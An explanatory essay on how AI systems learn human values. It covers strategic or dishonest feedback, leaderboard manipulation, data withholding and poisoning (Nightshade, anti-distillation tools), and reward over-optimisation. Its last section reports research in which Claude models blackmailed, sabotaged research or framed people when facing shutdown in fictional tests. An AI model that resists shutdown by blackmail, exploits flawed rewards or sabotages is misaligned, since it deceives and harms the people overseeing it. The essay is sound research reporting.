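Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% didn't, and the other answers were unclear. Some said they used private browsing or kept several accounts. These percentages are rough, since the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report it.

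Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 American users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025). To influence their own recommendations, 68 had deliberately interacted with something and 62 had deliberately avoided interacting with something. Thirty-two had tried to influence what other people saw. Some wanted to help small creators, and others ignored posts they considered harmful to keep them from spreading.

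Both surveys recruited people from online research panels. They suggest that many users behave strategically at least occasionally, but they don't measure what share of their clicks this affects, because someone who once ignored an advert is counted the same as someone who plans every like.

Strategic clicks can even improve a recommender. Fedorova and colleagues show that a system that learns only the main patterns in its data can miss a minority's tastes, and that other users can correct this by deliberately boosting something the minority likes. In their simulation, which used data from Goodreads, a website for readers, most fans of popular books added a few niche titles and authors to their histories. Recommendations for niche readers improved with very little loss of overall accuracy, even though the additions misrepresented the tastes of the people who made them.

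### Misreporting in comparisons

Annotators who compare chatbot answers can also gain by misreporting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, because ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Everyone thinks C is the worst, but the two who favour B claim to prefer C to A:

| Answer | Win rate if everyone is honest | Win rate if two misreport |
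|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

The two annotators have put B first without changing any comparison that involves B.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single strategic annotator can make the result of a method for combining different people's preferences almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the annotator gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about. This is a worst case, and the paper doesn't measure how often real annotators try anything similar. An annotator who will never use the finished system may have little reason to try.

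Many bad labels come from carelessness rather than strategy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found error rates above 20% in many preference datasets, and that tired or unqualified annotators may choose at random to save effort. If careful annotators would choose one answer 88% of the time, but a fifth of annotators choose at random, that answer's win rate falls to about 80%. The inferred gap between the two answers' scores falls from 2 to 1.4, but the better answer still ranks first. Strategic errors push the scores in a chosen direction, so they can reverse the ranking, and collecting more answers from the same people won't average them out.

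### What honesty costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that preventing manipulation completely can greatly reduce the average benefit. With k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Roughly, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

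Following one person can go badly. Suppose each of ten people has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.9 to everybody. A system that gives one person their favourite produces an average benefit of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the compromise. Choosing the person at random doesn't help, because every favourite has the same average benefit.

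Such cases may be rare, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids them under extra assumptions. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately, then takes the median weight across annotators for each feature of an answer, allowing for uncertainty. Annotators can still gain a little by misreporting, but they gain less as each supplies more comparisons. With enough people and data, the result approaches the best possible. However, the method assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, which a chatbot often can't do because a more thorough answer is usually longer too.

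The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. In the college chatbot example, three in four students prefer to leave out the Pell Grant, so the median would leave it out no matter how much the others lost. One strategyproof rule that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse has the same limitation, because people vote on each decision without indicating how strongly they feel. A rule that accepted people's claims about how strongly they feel would help the poorer students but would also give everyone else a reason to exaggerate.

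Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and does what they want. They prove that a single model can have the same average effect on people's welfare as this lottery. In the college example, the grant would be mentioned about a quarter of the time under the lottery, so the minority would get some of what it wants. They assume that the designer can describe everyone's preferences as weights on a known list of features.

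Developers could pay people for honesty instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can encourage truthful answers to subjective questions, even when nobody can check the answers immediately. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. The payment would also have to outweigh whatever the annotator hoped to gain by changing the system.

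Another approach is to train the rule itself, penalising it whenever a simulated participant finds a lie that benefits them. Researchers have done this for auctions, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that a weak search for such lies can make a rule look safer than it is.

### When the system expects people to mislead it

A learner can try to correct for the possibility that people may mislead it. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) models a user who controls which data the learner sees, and a learner that accounts for this when interpreting the data.

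Suppose a shopping service has to decide how strictly to filter out sponsored products, on a scale from 0 to 1. The service's ideal setting depends on data that only the user has, and the user always wants a setting 0.1 higher. If the service uses the data without correcting it, the user will supply data that points to a setting 0.1 too high. If the service subtracts 0.1, the user will add 0.2, and so on, so precise reports soon become useless.

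A vague report can still work. Suppose the user's data indicates only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at t. If the service initially considers every setting equally likely, it will choose the middle of the range in each case, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". A user exactly on the line must have no reason to prefer either report, so the setting they want, t + b, must be halfway between the two:

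t + b = ½ · (t/2 + (1 + t)/2), which gives t = ½ − 2b

When b is 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and the service chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. When b reaches 0.25, the line is at 0 and every user reports "high", so the service learns nothing.

Conflict can do less damage when there is more than one setting to choose. Aryal and colleagues prove that if the learner's uncertainty is the same in every direction, the learner still gets some information however large the conflict is, because the two sides can communicate about what they agree on. The model assumes that each side knows exactly what the other wants, which is rarely true of a platform and its users. Still, the result suggests that if a platform serves its users badly, the data it gets from those who notice will be less informative.

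### Steering a model with honest answers

Even if everyone gives honest feedback, whoever collects it can influence the result by choosing who reviews which answer. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tends to judge health answers unsafe, and Bob, who tends to judge political answers unsafe. If Alice reviews the health answer and Bob reviews the political one, both answers are more likely to be labelled unsafe than if the two reviewers swapped. Either way, each person does one review and each answer gets one, so an audit that only counted reviews would find nothing wrong.

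The researchers tested this on existing collections of judgements by selecting some of the recorded answers and training models on them. In four tests on chatbot safety, they chose reviewers whose past judgements suggested they would be strict, and compared the results with neutral assignments, which ignored past judgements. The share of new responses that the model flagged as unsafe rose by 63 percentage points in one test and by 5 to 9 points in the other three. One of these smaller increases could have been due to chance, and it became a decrease when the researchers compared against a different set of neutral assignments. In a task about hazards in road videos, they could move the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100.

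These effects vary too much to give a typical size, and the study doesn't show that anyone has done this in a real project. But in one of the safety tests, models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed on 13% of decisions, so the choice of reviewers can matter even when nobody tries to steer the result. Setting some of the assignments by a rule that ignores people's past judgements is a partial remedy. In the video task, this narrowed the gap between models steered in opposite directions.

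### Rankings of AI models

People have a stronger motive to manipulate public rankings of AI models, because the rankings affect publicity, funding and sales. Websites such as LMArena show visitors two anonymous answers and ask which is better, then use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation on more than 100,000 of these votes, covering 55 models. Voting dishonestly, choosing questions selectively and entering additional models could each raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and combining these methods could raise one by up to 45.

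The largest improvements required large-scale manipulation, and models already near the top were harder to move. The simulations show that such manipulation is possible, but not that any company has done it. They also show that a sincere vote can mislead if the visitor asks only questions that suit one model. Fleisig and colleagues propose defences against each kind of manipulation, but argue that even an impartially run ranking is vulnerable if it relies on this formula.

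### People who are trying to teach

People who know that a system is learning from them may also try to help it. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) found that people are very good at choosing examples to explain a complex concept, such as near misses, which almost fit the concept. Ordinary learning algorithms can't take full advantage of such examples, because they don't assume that anyone chose them to be informative.

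Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difference with a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary walker is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a teacher always takes the grass to make the point. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and the person takes the pavement:

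| What the robot assumes | Chance that grass is allowed | What goes wrong if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| The person is walking normally | 33% | It stays unsure although a teacher has given a clear signal |
| The person is teaching | 0% | It rules out the grass although the person had no message |

Milli and Dragan prove that, if the person and robot have the same goal, a robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary walker does at least as well as one that mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher. The first robot does at least as well with a teacher as it would with an ordinary walker, because the teacher is trying to help it. With an ordinary walker, it would do at least as well as the second robot, because its assumption about the person would be correct.

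They checked this with data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. These teachers often visited several safe colours or circled over safe tiles to show that the tiles were harmless.

Mistaking ordinary walkers for teachers was the worse error, as the theorem predicts. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the robot did at least as well by assuming they were behaving ordinarily. One reason is that only 70% of the would-be teachers fitted the model of teaching better than the model of ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan then gave the robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted the teachers' routes much better, but the robot's guesses about the tiles didn't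 improve. They also prove that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want.

The grid had only eight possible answers, and the teachers wanted the learner to find the right one. A learner can't assume this about someone like Cleo, who reports 10 when she wants 6.

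## How do workers and artists withhold or spoil the record?

Cleo exaggerated because she wanted the assistant to learn from her and cook spicier food. Other people would rather a system didn't learn from them at all, often because they expect it to replace them or imitate them without payment. Some withdraw their data, and others provide data that looks normal but teaches the system nothing useful.

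### Copies of colleagues in China

In April 2026, an open-source project called colleague.skill went viral in China. It was advertised as a way to turn a worker's chats and documents into an AI agent that imitates how that person works. In *Colleague Skill*, Jiang describes it as a meme among young workers already worried about their jobs.

Within a week, Koki Xu responded with anti-distillation.skill. "Distillation" here means turning a person's expertise into an AI system that the employer keeps. According to Caixin Global (2026), the tool replaces the important insights in a work document with "correct but useless nonsense", while the worker keeps the original. A third tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers identify the skills that are hardest to replace, such as critical judgement, so they can hand over only routine procedures.

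Suppose an engineer's notes include, "Never release on a Friday. Payments failed one weekend in March, and small shops couldn't pay their staff." The emptied version might be, "Choose a suitable release date and consider all stakeholders." An employer checking it would find no errors, but it fits almost any set of priorities and no longer shows that the engineer puts the shops ahead of an early release.

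Anti-distillation.skill attracted more than 4 million views, which shows interest but not use. There are no public figures on how many workers gave their employers emptied documents, or on whether any company's AI system got worse as a result. Some people quoted by The World of Chinese (2026) believe the threat to workers is exaggerated, and they may be right, but it isn't imaginary. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a gaming media company in Shandong where staff could put questions to an AI model trained on the conversations and working habits of a colleague who had resigned.

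### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

On 21 April 2026, Meta told its American employees that software on their work computers would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of their screens. Geo News' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that the company wanted the data to build agents that could do office work, because its models still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, covered more than 200 applications and websites. According to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*, the head of technology, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that they couldn't opt out on a work laptop.

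Employees worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that they were training their replacements. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work". Their fear of being replaced had some basis, since executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, according to the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Meta laid off 10% of its employees on 20 May, but called off planning for a second round in November.

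The protest became visible on 12 May, when employees at several American offices found leaflets that described the programme as an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and promoted a petition against it, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). In June, after the petition had passed 1,500 signatures, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for full exemptions, but the petitioners still wanted the programme scrapped.

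Meta halted the programme on 22 June for a different reason. An employee had reported that the whole company could access the collected data. Quartz (2026) lists private conversations and performance data among the exposed material, and one employee said the material included tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended and that the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta has indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned, but hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data.

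Protest therefore led to the pauses and exemptions, and the data exposure stopped the collection. There is no public evidence that employees spoiled the data by faking clicks or typing nonsense.

Meta had a reasonable case for wanting recordings, because a model that is meant to use menus as people do needs examples of people using them. Common Dreams reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that models learn from watching "really smart people do things" and that no human was watching the recordings. The data was mainly meant to teach skills, so gaps in it might do little harm. They would matter more if a model were meant to learn what office workers care about. If people pause the recording to read a letter from the hospital or to message a friend about redundancies, the remaining record makes it look as though employees never think about either.

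### What artists and writers can do

Most artists and writers can't petition an employer, but they can ask developers not to use their work. A website can publish a robots.txt file listing the pages that automated crawlers should not collect, though crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains used in well-known training datasets. In a single year, new restrictions came to cover about 5% of the text in C4, a large collection of web pages, and at least 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources.

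In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools that block crawlers. But many of the artists lacked the technical knowledge to use these tools or couldn't control the settings of the sites that hosted their work. Even a successful opt-out affects only future collection, and it may not cover copies that other people have posted.

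Image-protection tools are meant to work without a developer's cooperation. A team at the University of Chicago made two of the best known, Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze makes changes that people barely notice, but a model trained on the altered pictures learns the wrong style and imitates the artist badly. Nightshade is more aggressive, and a model trained on enough of its altered pictures may produce a cat when someone asks for a dog. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil a model's response to one prompt. The team presents Nightshade as a defence against companies that ignore opt-outs, since it makes collecting pictures without permission riskier.

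The team reported that Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time in normal conditions, and more than 85% of the time against the countermeasures they tried. But Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that simple, widely available image processing was enough to defeat Glaze and similar tools. In *LightShed*, Foerster and colleagues (2025) detected pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could largely undo the changes.

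The makers of such tools can release better versions, but an artist can't update copies that other people have already downloaded. A developer can keep those copies until someone finds a way round the protection. The tools are therefore more useful against people who copy art carelessly than against a determined company. A company that detected the altered pictures might also discard them, which would still keep the artist's work out of the record.

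### How a record of true statements can mislead

Withdrawal makes a record smaller, which is often harmless. It also biases the record if the people who leave have different values from those who stay.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an image generator should imitate living artists on request, and tries to find out from what 1,000 artists have written online. Of these artists, 600 object to imitation and 400 don't mind. Those who object are more likely to block the developer's crawler:

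| Group | Object | Don't mind | Share who object |
|---|---|---|---|
| All artists | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Artists who withdraw | 420 | 40 | 91% |
| Artists who stay | 180 | 360 | 33% |

All the artists who stay write honestly, and the developer reads them correctly, but it still concludes that two-thirds of artists don't mind, when most object. Collecting more data wouldn't help. With 10,000 artists and the same rates of withdrawal, 1,800 of the 5,400 who stayed would object, which is still 33%.

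The developer could correct the error if it knew how likely each kind of artist was to stay. Here, 30% of those who object stayed, and 90% of the others did. Dividing the 180 objectors who stayed by 0.3 gives the true total of 600, and dividing the 360 others who stayed by 0.9 gives the true total of 400. But the developer can't calculate these rates from the record, because it omits the artists who left. If the developer knows only that 460 artists withdrew, the true share who object could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the 460 object, to 64%, if all of them do. A short survey of those who left would narrow the range, though people who have blocked a company's crawler may not answer its questions.

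People's reasons for withdrawing from tracking matter more than how many withdraw. Some Meta employees complained that the tracking software drained their laptop batteries. If people withdrew only for that reason, and battery life was unrelated to their values, those who stayed would still be representative. But people who withdraw because they distrust the company or object to what it is building are likely to differ from their colleagues on the questions a value learner needs to answer.

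Emptied documents can cause the same bias. If only the workers who distrust their employer empty their notes, the detailed notes all come from people who trust it. A system trained on them could learn that experienced staff generally put the company's interests first.

### How few people can shift a model

A small group can't change an average much by leaving. The 1,800 people who signed the petition at Meta were about 2% of its 78,000 employees. Suppose half of the employees, including everyone who signed, hold some view. If all the signers withdrew their data, support for that view in the record would fall only from 50% to about 49%.

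Small groups can do more by staying and coordinating what they contribute. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, consider a company that trains a model on everyone's data while a fraction α of the people change theirs according to a shared plan. In one such plan, the members' data all have a feature that is rare elsewhere, and the group links this feature to the answer it wants from the model. If the model makes the best possible predictions from the data it receives, then:

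Success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · Δ · ξ

Success is how often the model gives the group's answer when a member's data has the feature. ξ is the share of ordinary data that has the feature, and Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data favours some other answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a job website trains a model on a million CVs and 1,000 freelancers coordinate, so α is 0.1%. If 50 in a million ordinary CVs have the feature and Δ is 1, the group succeeds at least 95% of the time. The model learns the group's pattern because the freelancers supply about 1,000 of the 1,050 CVs with that feature. If 1% of ordinary CVs had the feature, the group would supply 1,000 of roughly 11,000 such CVs, and the formula would no longer guarantee any success.

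The freelancers gain control over one rare kind of case, which is much easier than changing what the model learns about people in general. If ordinary data favours one answer by 60% to 40%, a group that always gives the other answer must supply more than a sixth of all the data to reverse the majority.

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory with more than 2,000 training runs on freelancers' CVs, and the results matched it closely. In a later test with music playlists, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found that fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get a song recommended up to 40 times as often as other songs that appeared equally often in the data. *Performative Prediction* (2023) also mentions research on using such methods to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms.

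*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that a group with more members has more data for working out an effective strategy. The same fraction of users may therefore have more influence on a large platform than on a small one.

Other conditions make coordination harder. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers companies that train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. This protects individuals, but it also weakens a group trying to influence the model. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that real campaigns are also often fragmented. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) studies groups with different aims, such as one that promotes artist A and another that tries to reduce artist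 B's audience, and finds that they can interfere with each other.

The CV and playlist results come from researchers who knew a lot about the model they were trying to influence. Workers at a company like Meta usually know much less, and they would have to organise without their employer noticing. Success would also be weak evidence of what most people value, because coordinating is meant to give a few people more influence than their numbers would.

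### The arguments for withholding and for collecting

The case for resistance depends partly on who owns what a worker knows. Chen Tianhao, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, argues in The World of Chinese that the unwritten knowledge people develop at work should in principle belong to them, and that contracts should define who may use it. Chinese law allows employers to process personal data only when necessary for managing staff, according to Caixin Global, but a worker would find it extremely difficult to prove that a company had trained a model on their data. Workers who can't enforce a right to refuse may have no effective way to do so except by spoiling the data.

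Developers reply that they can't build good systems from the work that remains. In evidence to a House of Lords committee, published in January 2024, OpenAI said that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible, and that a model limited to books and drawings more than a century old wouldn't meet the needs of people today. This argument is stronger when the aim is to learn human values than for most other purposes, since a model trained only on such old work would learn the attitudes of people who died long ago. However, it shows only that developers need recent work, which they could pay for.

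Some experts cited by Caixin Global propose "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value created from their skills. Payment would probably persuade some people to stay in the record, but it would also affect who stayed. A flat fee means more to a struggling illustrator than to a successful one, and it wouldn't bring back an artist who objects to imitation at any price.

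## What is lost between the record and the trained system?

Suppose everyone answered honestly and withheld nothing, and the record even included the broken oven and the grandmother's flu. A developer would still have to turn the record into a training target, train a system to pursue it, and release the system into situations the record doesn't cover. Some of what people value can be lost at each step.

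### Leaving something out, or weighing it wrongly

A target may omit something people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who found conditions under which a single omission always leads to disaster. If the household assistant's target covers cost and nutrition but not calm evenings, the assistant will choose a meal that saves a few pence, however much shouting it causes.

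Cross and colleagues show that a target can include everything people care about and still lead to very bad results. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Suppose the budget covers ten improvements, each to either the quantity or the quality of meals. The owner values each quality improvement at 2 and each quantity improvement at 1, so the best plan is worth 20. If the agent has these weights reversed, it spends everything on quantity, which is worth 10 to the owner, the lowest value possible when the whole budget is spent.

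A powerful agent could provably end up at any outcome where improving one attribute would mean worsening another. For each of these outcomes, some target that values all the right attributes ranks it first. The proof assumes a limit on how much of each attribute is possible. The result is partly reassuring, because the restaurant agent at least won't waste its budget.

### Searching for high scores

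A reward model can be right about almost everything and still mislead a system that looks for the highest score. Suppose a reward model scores weekend plans for a family. One plan in 1,000 promises "a relaxing day that everyone will love" without naming any activity. The reward model gives such a plan 10, but it is worth −5 to the family. The reward model is exactly right about all the other plans, whose values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The assistant draws up some plans and picks the one with the highest score:

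| Plans considered | Chance that at least one is empty | Average score of the chosen plan | Average value to the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

Letting the assistant consider more plans helps at first, because the best of 100 ordinary plans is better than the best of ten. With thousands of plans, the assistant nearly always finds one that the reward model scores too highly. The chosen plan's score keeps rising after its real value has started to fall, which researchers call *reward over-optimisation*.

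Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in a 2023 experiment described in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). One reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for people, so the researchers could check the true value of any answer. They then optimised a language model against a different, less accurate reward model and used the KL divergence, K, to measure how far its behaviour had moved from where it started. When a system picks the best of N answers, K is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.4 for the best of ten and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The gold score rose roughly in line with √K at first, then levelled off or fell.

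Over-optimisation is still a problem, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it looks much the same across training methods and model sizes. Developers can slow it by collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model, but each round helps less than the one before. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that larger reward models lead to better results, but also that more capable agents often exploit a flawed reward, scoring higher on it than less capable agents but getting a lower true reward.

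### How far to push a reward model

Developers usually respond by limiting K, which keeps the system close to its original behaviour. Aouad and colleagues asked how that limit should depend on the number of human comparisons, and proved that:

Gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is the average improvement over the original system, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true values. M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm limits the gain. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the system has learned all it can from the comparisons, and moving further only risks over-optimisation.

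The logarithm appears because excellent answers are rare. The best of n draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If p is 1, the ceiling is about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by little more than a third.

They tested this by having a large reward model judge pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these judgements, used them to choose among as many as 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the best result from each model. The best result grew with the amount of data about as slowly as the theory predicts. This held for three sizes of reward model, and also when random noise reversed a third of the judgements. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm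 fitted nearly as well as its square root, but growth in proportion to M clearly did not fit.

An AI model supplied all the "human" preferences in this experiment, and the researchers selected answers instead of training a language model to produce them. Their theory also assumes that the comparisons are accurate apart from random noise. If every annotator rewards an assistant for hiding error messages, as in Lang and colleagues' example, more comparisons will only reinforce the high scores that the reward model gives to hiding them.

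### When a single mistake is enough

Cross and colleagues consider what happens when the search has no limit. In their model, researchers train an agent, check that its values are close enough to people's, and release it to optimise the world with ever greater power. The agent's values are *catastrophic* if, as its power grows, the average value of the outcome to people approaches the lowest possible. This must hold for every starting state of the world and every optimisation method the agent might use.

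The first case is a world with a finite number of states, where the researchers can guarantee that the agent misjudges at most a share β of them. If people regard no state as perfect, catastrophic values can meet this guarantee whenever it allows even one misjudged state, which means whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states.

Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, one for each of two trains:

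| State | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states, but it will cause the crash. With 20 switches there would be about a million states, and the researchers would have to rule out an error about any of them. The requirement is looser if people regard some states as perfect, because the agent's values would then lead to catastrophe only if they were also wrong about every perfect state.

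The result is stronger for a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of atoms in a box. Here the researchers can guarantee that the chance of a disagreement larger than α at a randomly chosen state is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can meet this guarantee however small α and β are. They start with people's real values and add a spike at the worst state, tall enough to make it the state the agent values most. The spike can be so narrow that random tests would almost never sample a state within it.

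Hong and colleagues' contrived people had a similar spike, but it mattered only if the recorded actions happened to fall on it. An unlimited optimiser looks for the highest point, which is the spike, so it doesn't depend on chance to find it.

The theorem shows that such values exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say the spike is unnatural, and they expect the most natural values that pass a strict check to be good. Real systems also have limited power. If the spike covers a billionth of all states, an agent that tries 1,000 states at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

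For this reason, they suggest studying designs that limit optimisation, such as the *quantiliser*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from the best-scoring actions instead of always taking the top one. Suppose that, of a million possible actions, the one with the highest score is disastrous. A system that maximises the score will always choose it. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% will choose among 10,000 actions, so it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the disastrous one. However, when the scores are right, it will rarely pick the best action.

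### Predicting a system in a new situation

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), calls generalisation the "fundamental challenge of AI alignment". As AI systems become more capable, they meet situations less and less like their training, and people can't be sure what the systems will do. Developers then have to infer what produced the behaviour they see, just as a value learner does with people.

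Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much a system's behaviour can reveal under generous assumptions. They assumed that the system always chooses what it expects to work best, that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in training, and that observers know what it is trying to achieve.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Success also depends on blood pressure, and two in five training patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has seen:

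| Patients | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, under both sets of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the other | 80% | 40% |

The AI's behaviour in training can't show which beliefs it has, so nobody can tell which treatment it will choose. The training data shows what happens at this blood pressure only for the two in five patients who already had it. Treatment A worked for half of them and treatment B for all. Nobody has seen how the other three in five would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure. Among the new patients, A's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and B's from 40% to 100%.

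If nine in ten training patients had already been at this level, with the same success rates, the ranges would be 45% to 55% for A and 90% to 100% for B, so the AI would certainly choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out decisions in this way, and that watching the system in several environments narrows the ranges. But if observers know only that something about a variable such as blood pressure will change, but not how, they can't rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have seen.

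Prediction is even harder when observers don't know the system's goal. If the medical AI has learned to pursue something other than patients' health, and observers don't know how the two are related, they can learn nothing about its choice in the new situation from its behaviour in training. These limits apply when observers study only behaviour. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings and change how they train it.

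### Teaching the reasons as well as the behaviour

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would carry over to new situations. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI reads emails showing that someone is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

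Kutasov and colleagues think this happened mainly because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas in these tests the model acted on its own, using tools such as email. The researchers suggest that it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

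They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different sets of extra training examples, then averaged its misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process:

| What the extra examples show | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | – | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
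| An AI resists and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% is surprisingly high, because the researchers used about 10,000 examples, and in every one the AI resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. Selecting examples with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training worked even less well. The researchers believe this reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations.

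To get examples that included reasons, the researchers gave the AI writing the examples extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training, so that the model was trained only on the resulting behaviour and explanations.

The advice examples were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. In one, a security engineer at a power company asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and says that people at the company should decide. The model trained on this small set also did best overall on a separate automated audit. Training on close imitations of the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on other audits. A developer who relied on such training could make the tests less likely to reveal a problem that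 the model still has.

The reasons may not explain the whole effect. The extra instructions also told the AI to respect rules and defer to people, so they may have changed the lesson as well as explaining it. For the advice set, the most important step was the last, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

In other experiments, training models on documents about the constitution together with stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning. Models learned the facts of the constitution better from documents than from the same material written as questions and answers.

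These results come from older models and artificial dilemmas. AI systems wrote the examples, documents and stories, guided by a constitution that Anthropic had written, so the training data wasn't a record of what people do or say. The experiments are good evidence that a developer can get a model to act more reliably on a specification it already has, but they don't show whether the specification matches what people value. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encouraged that.

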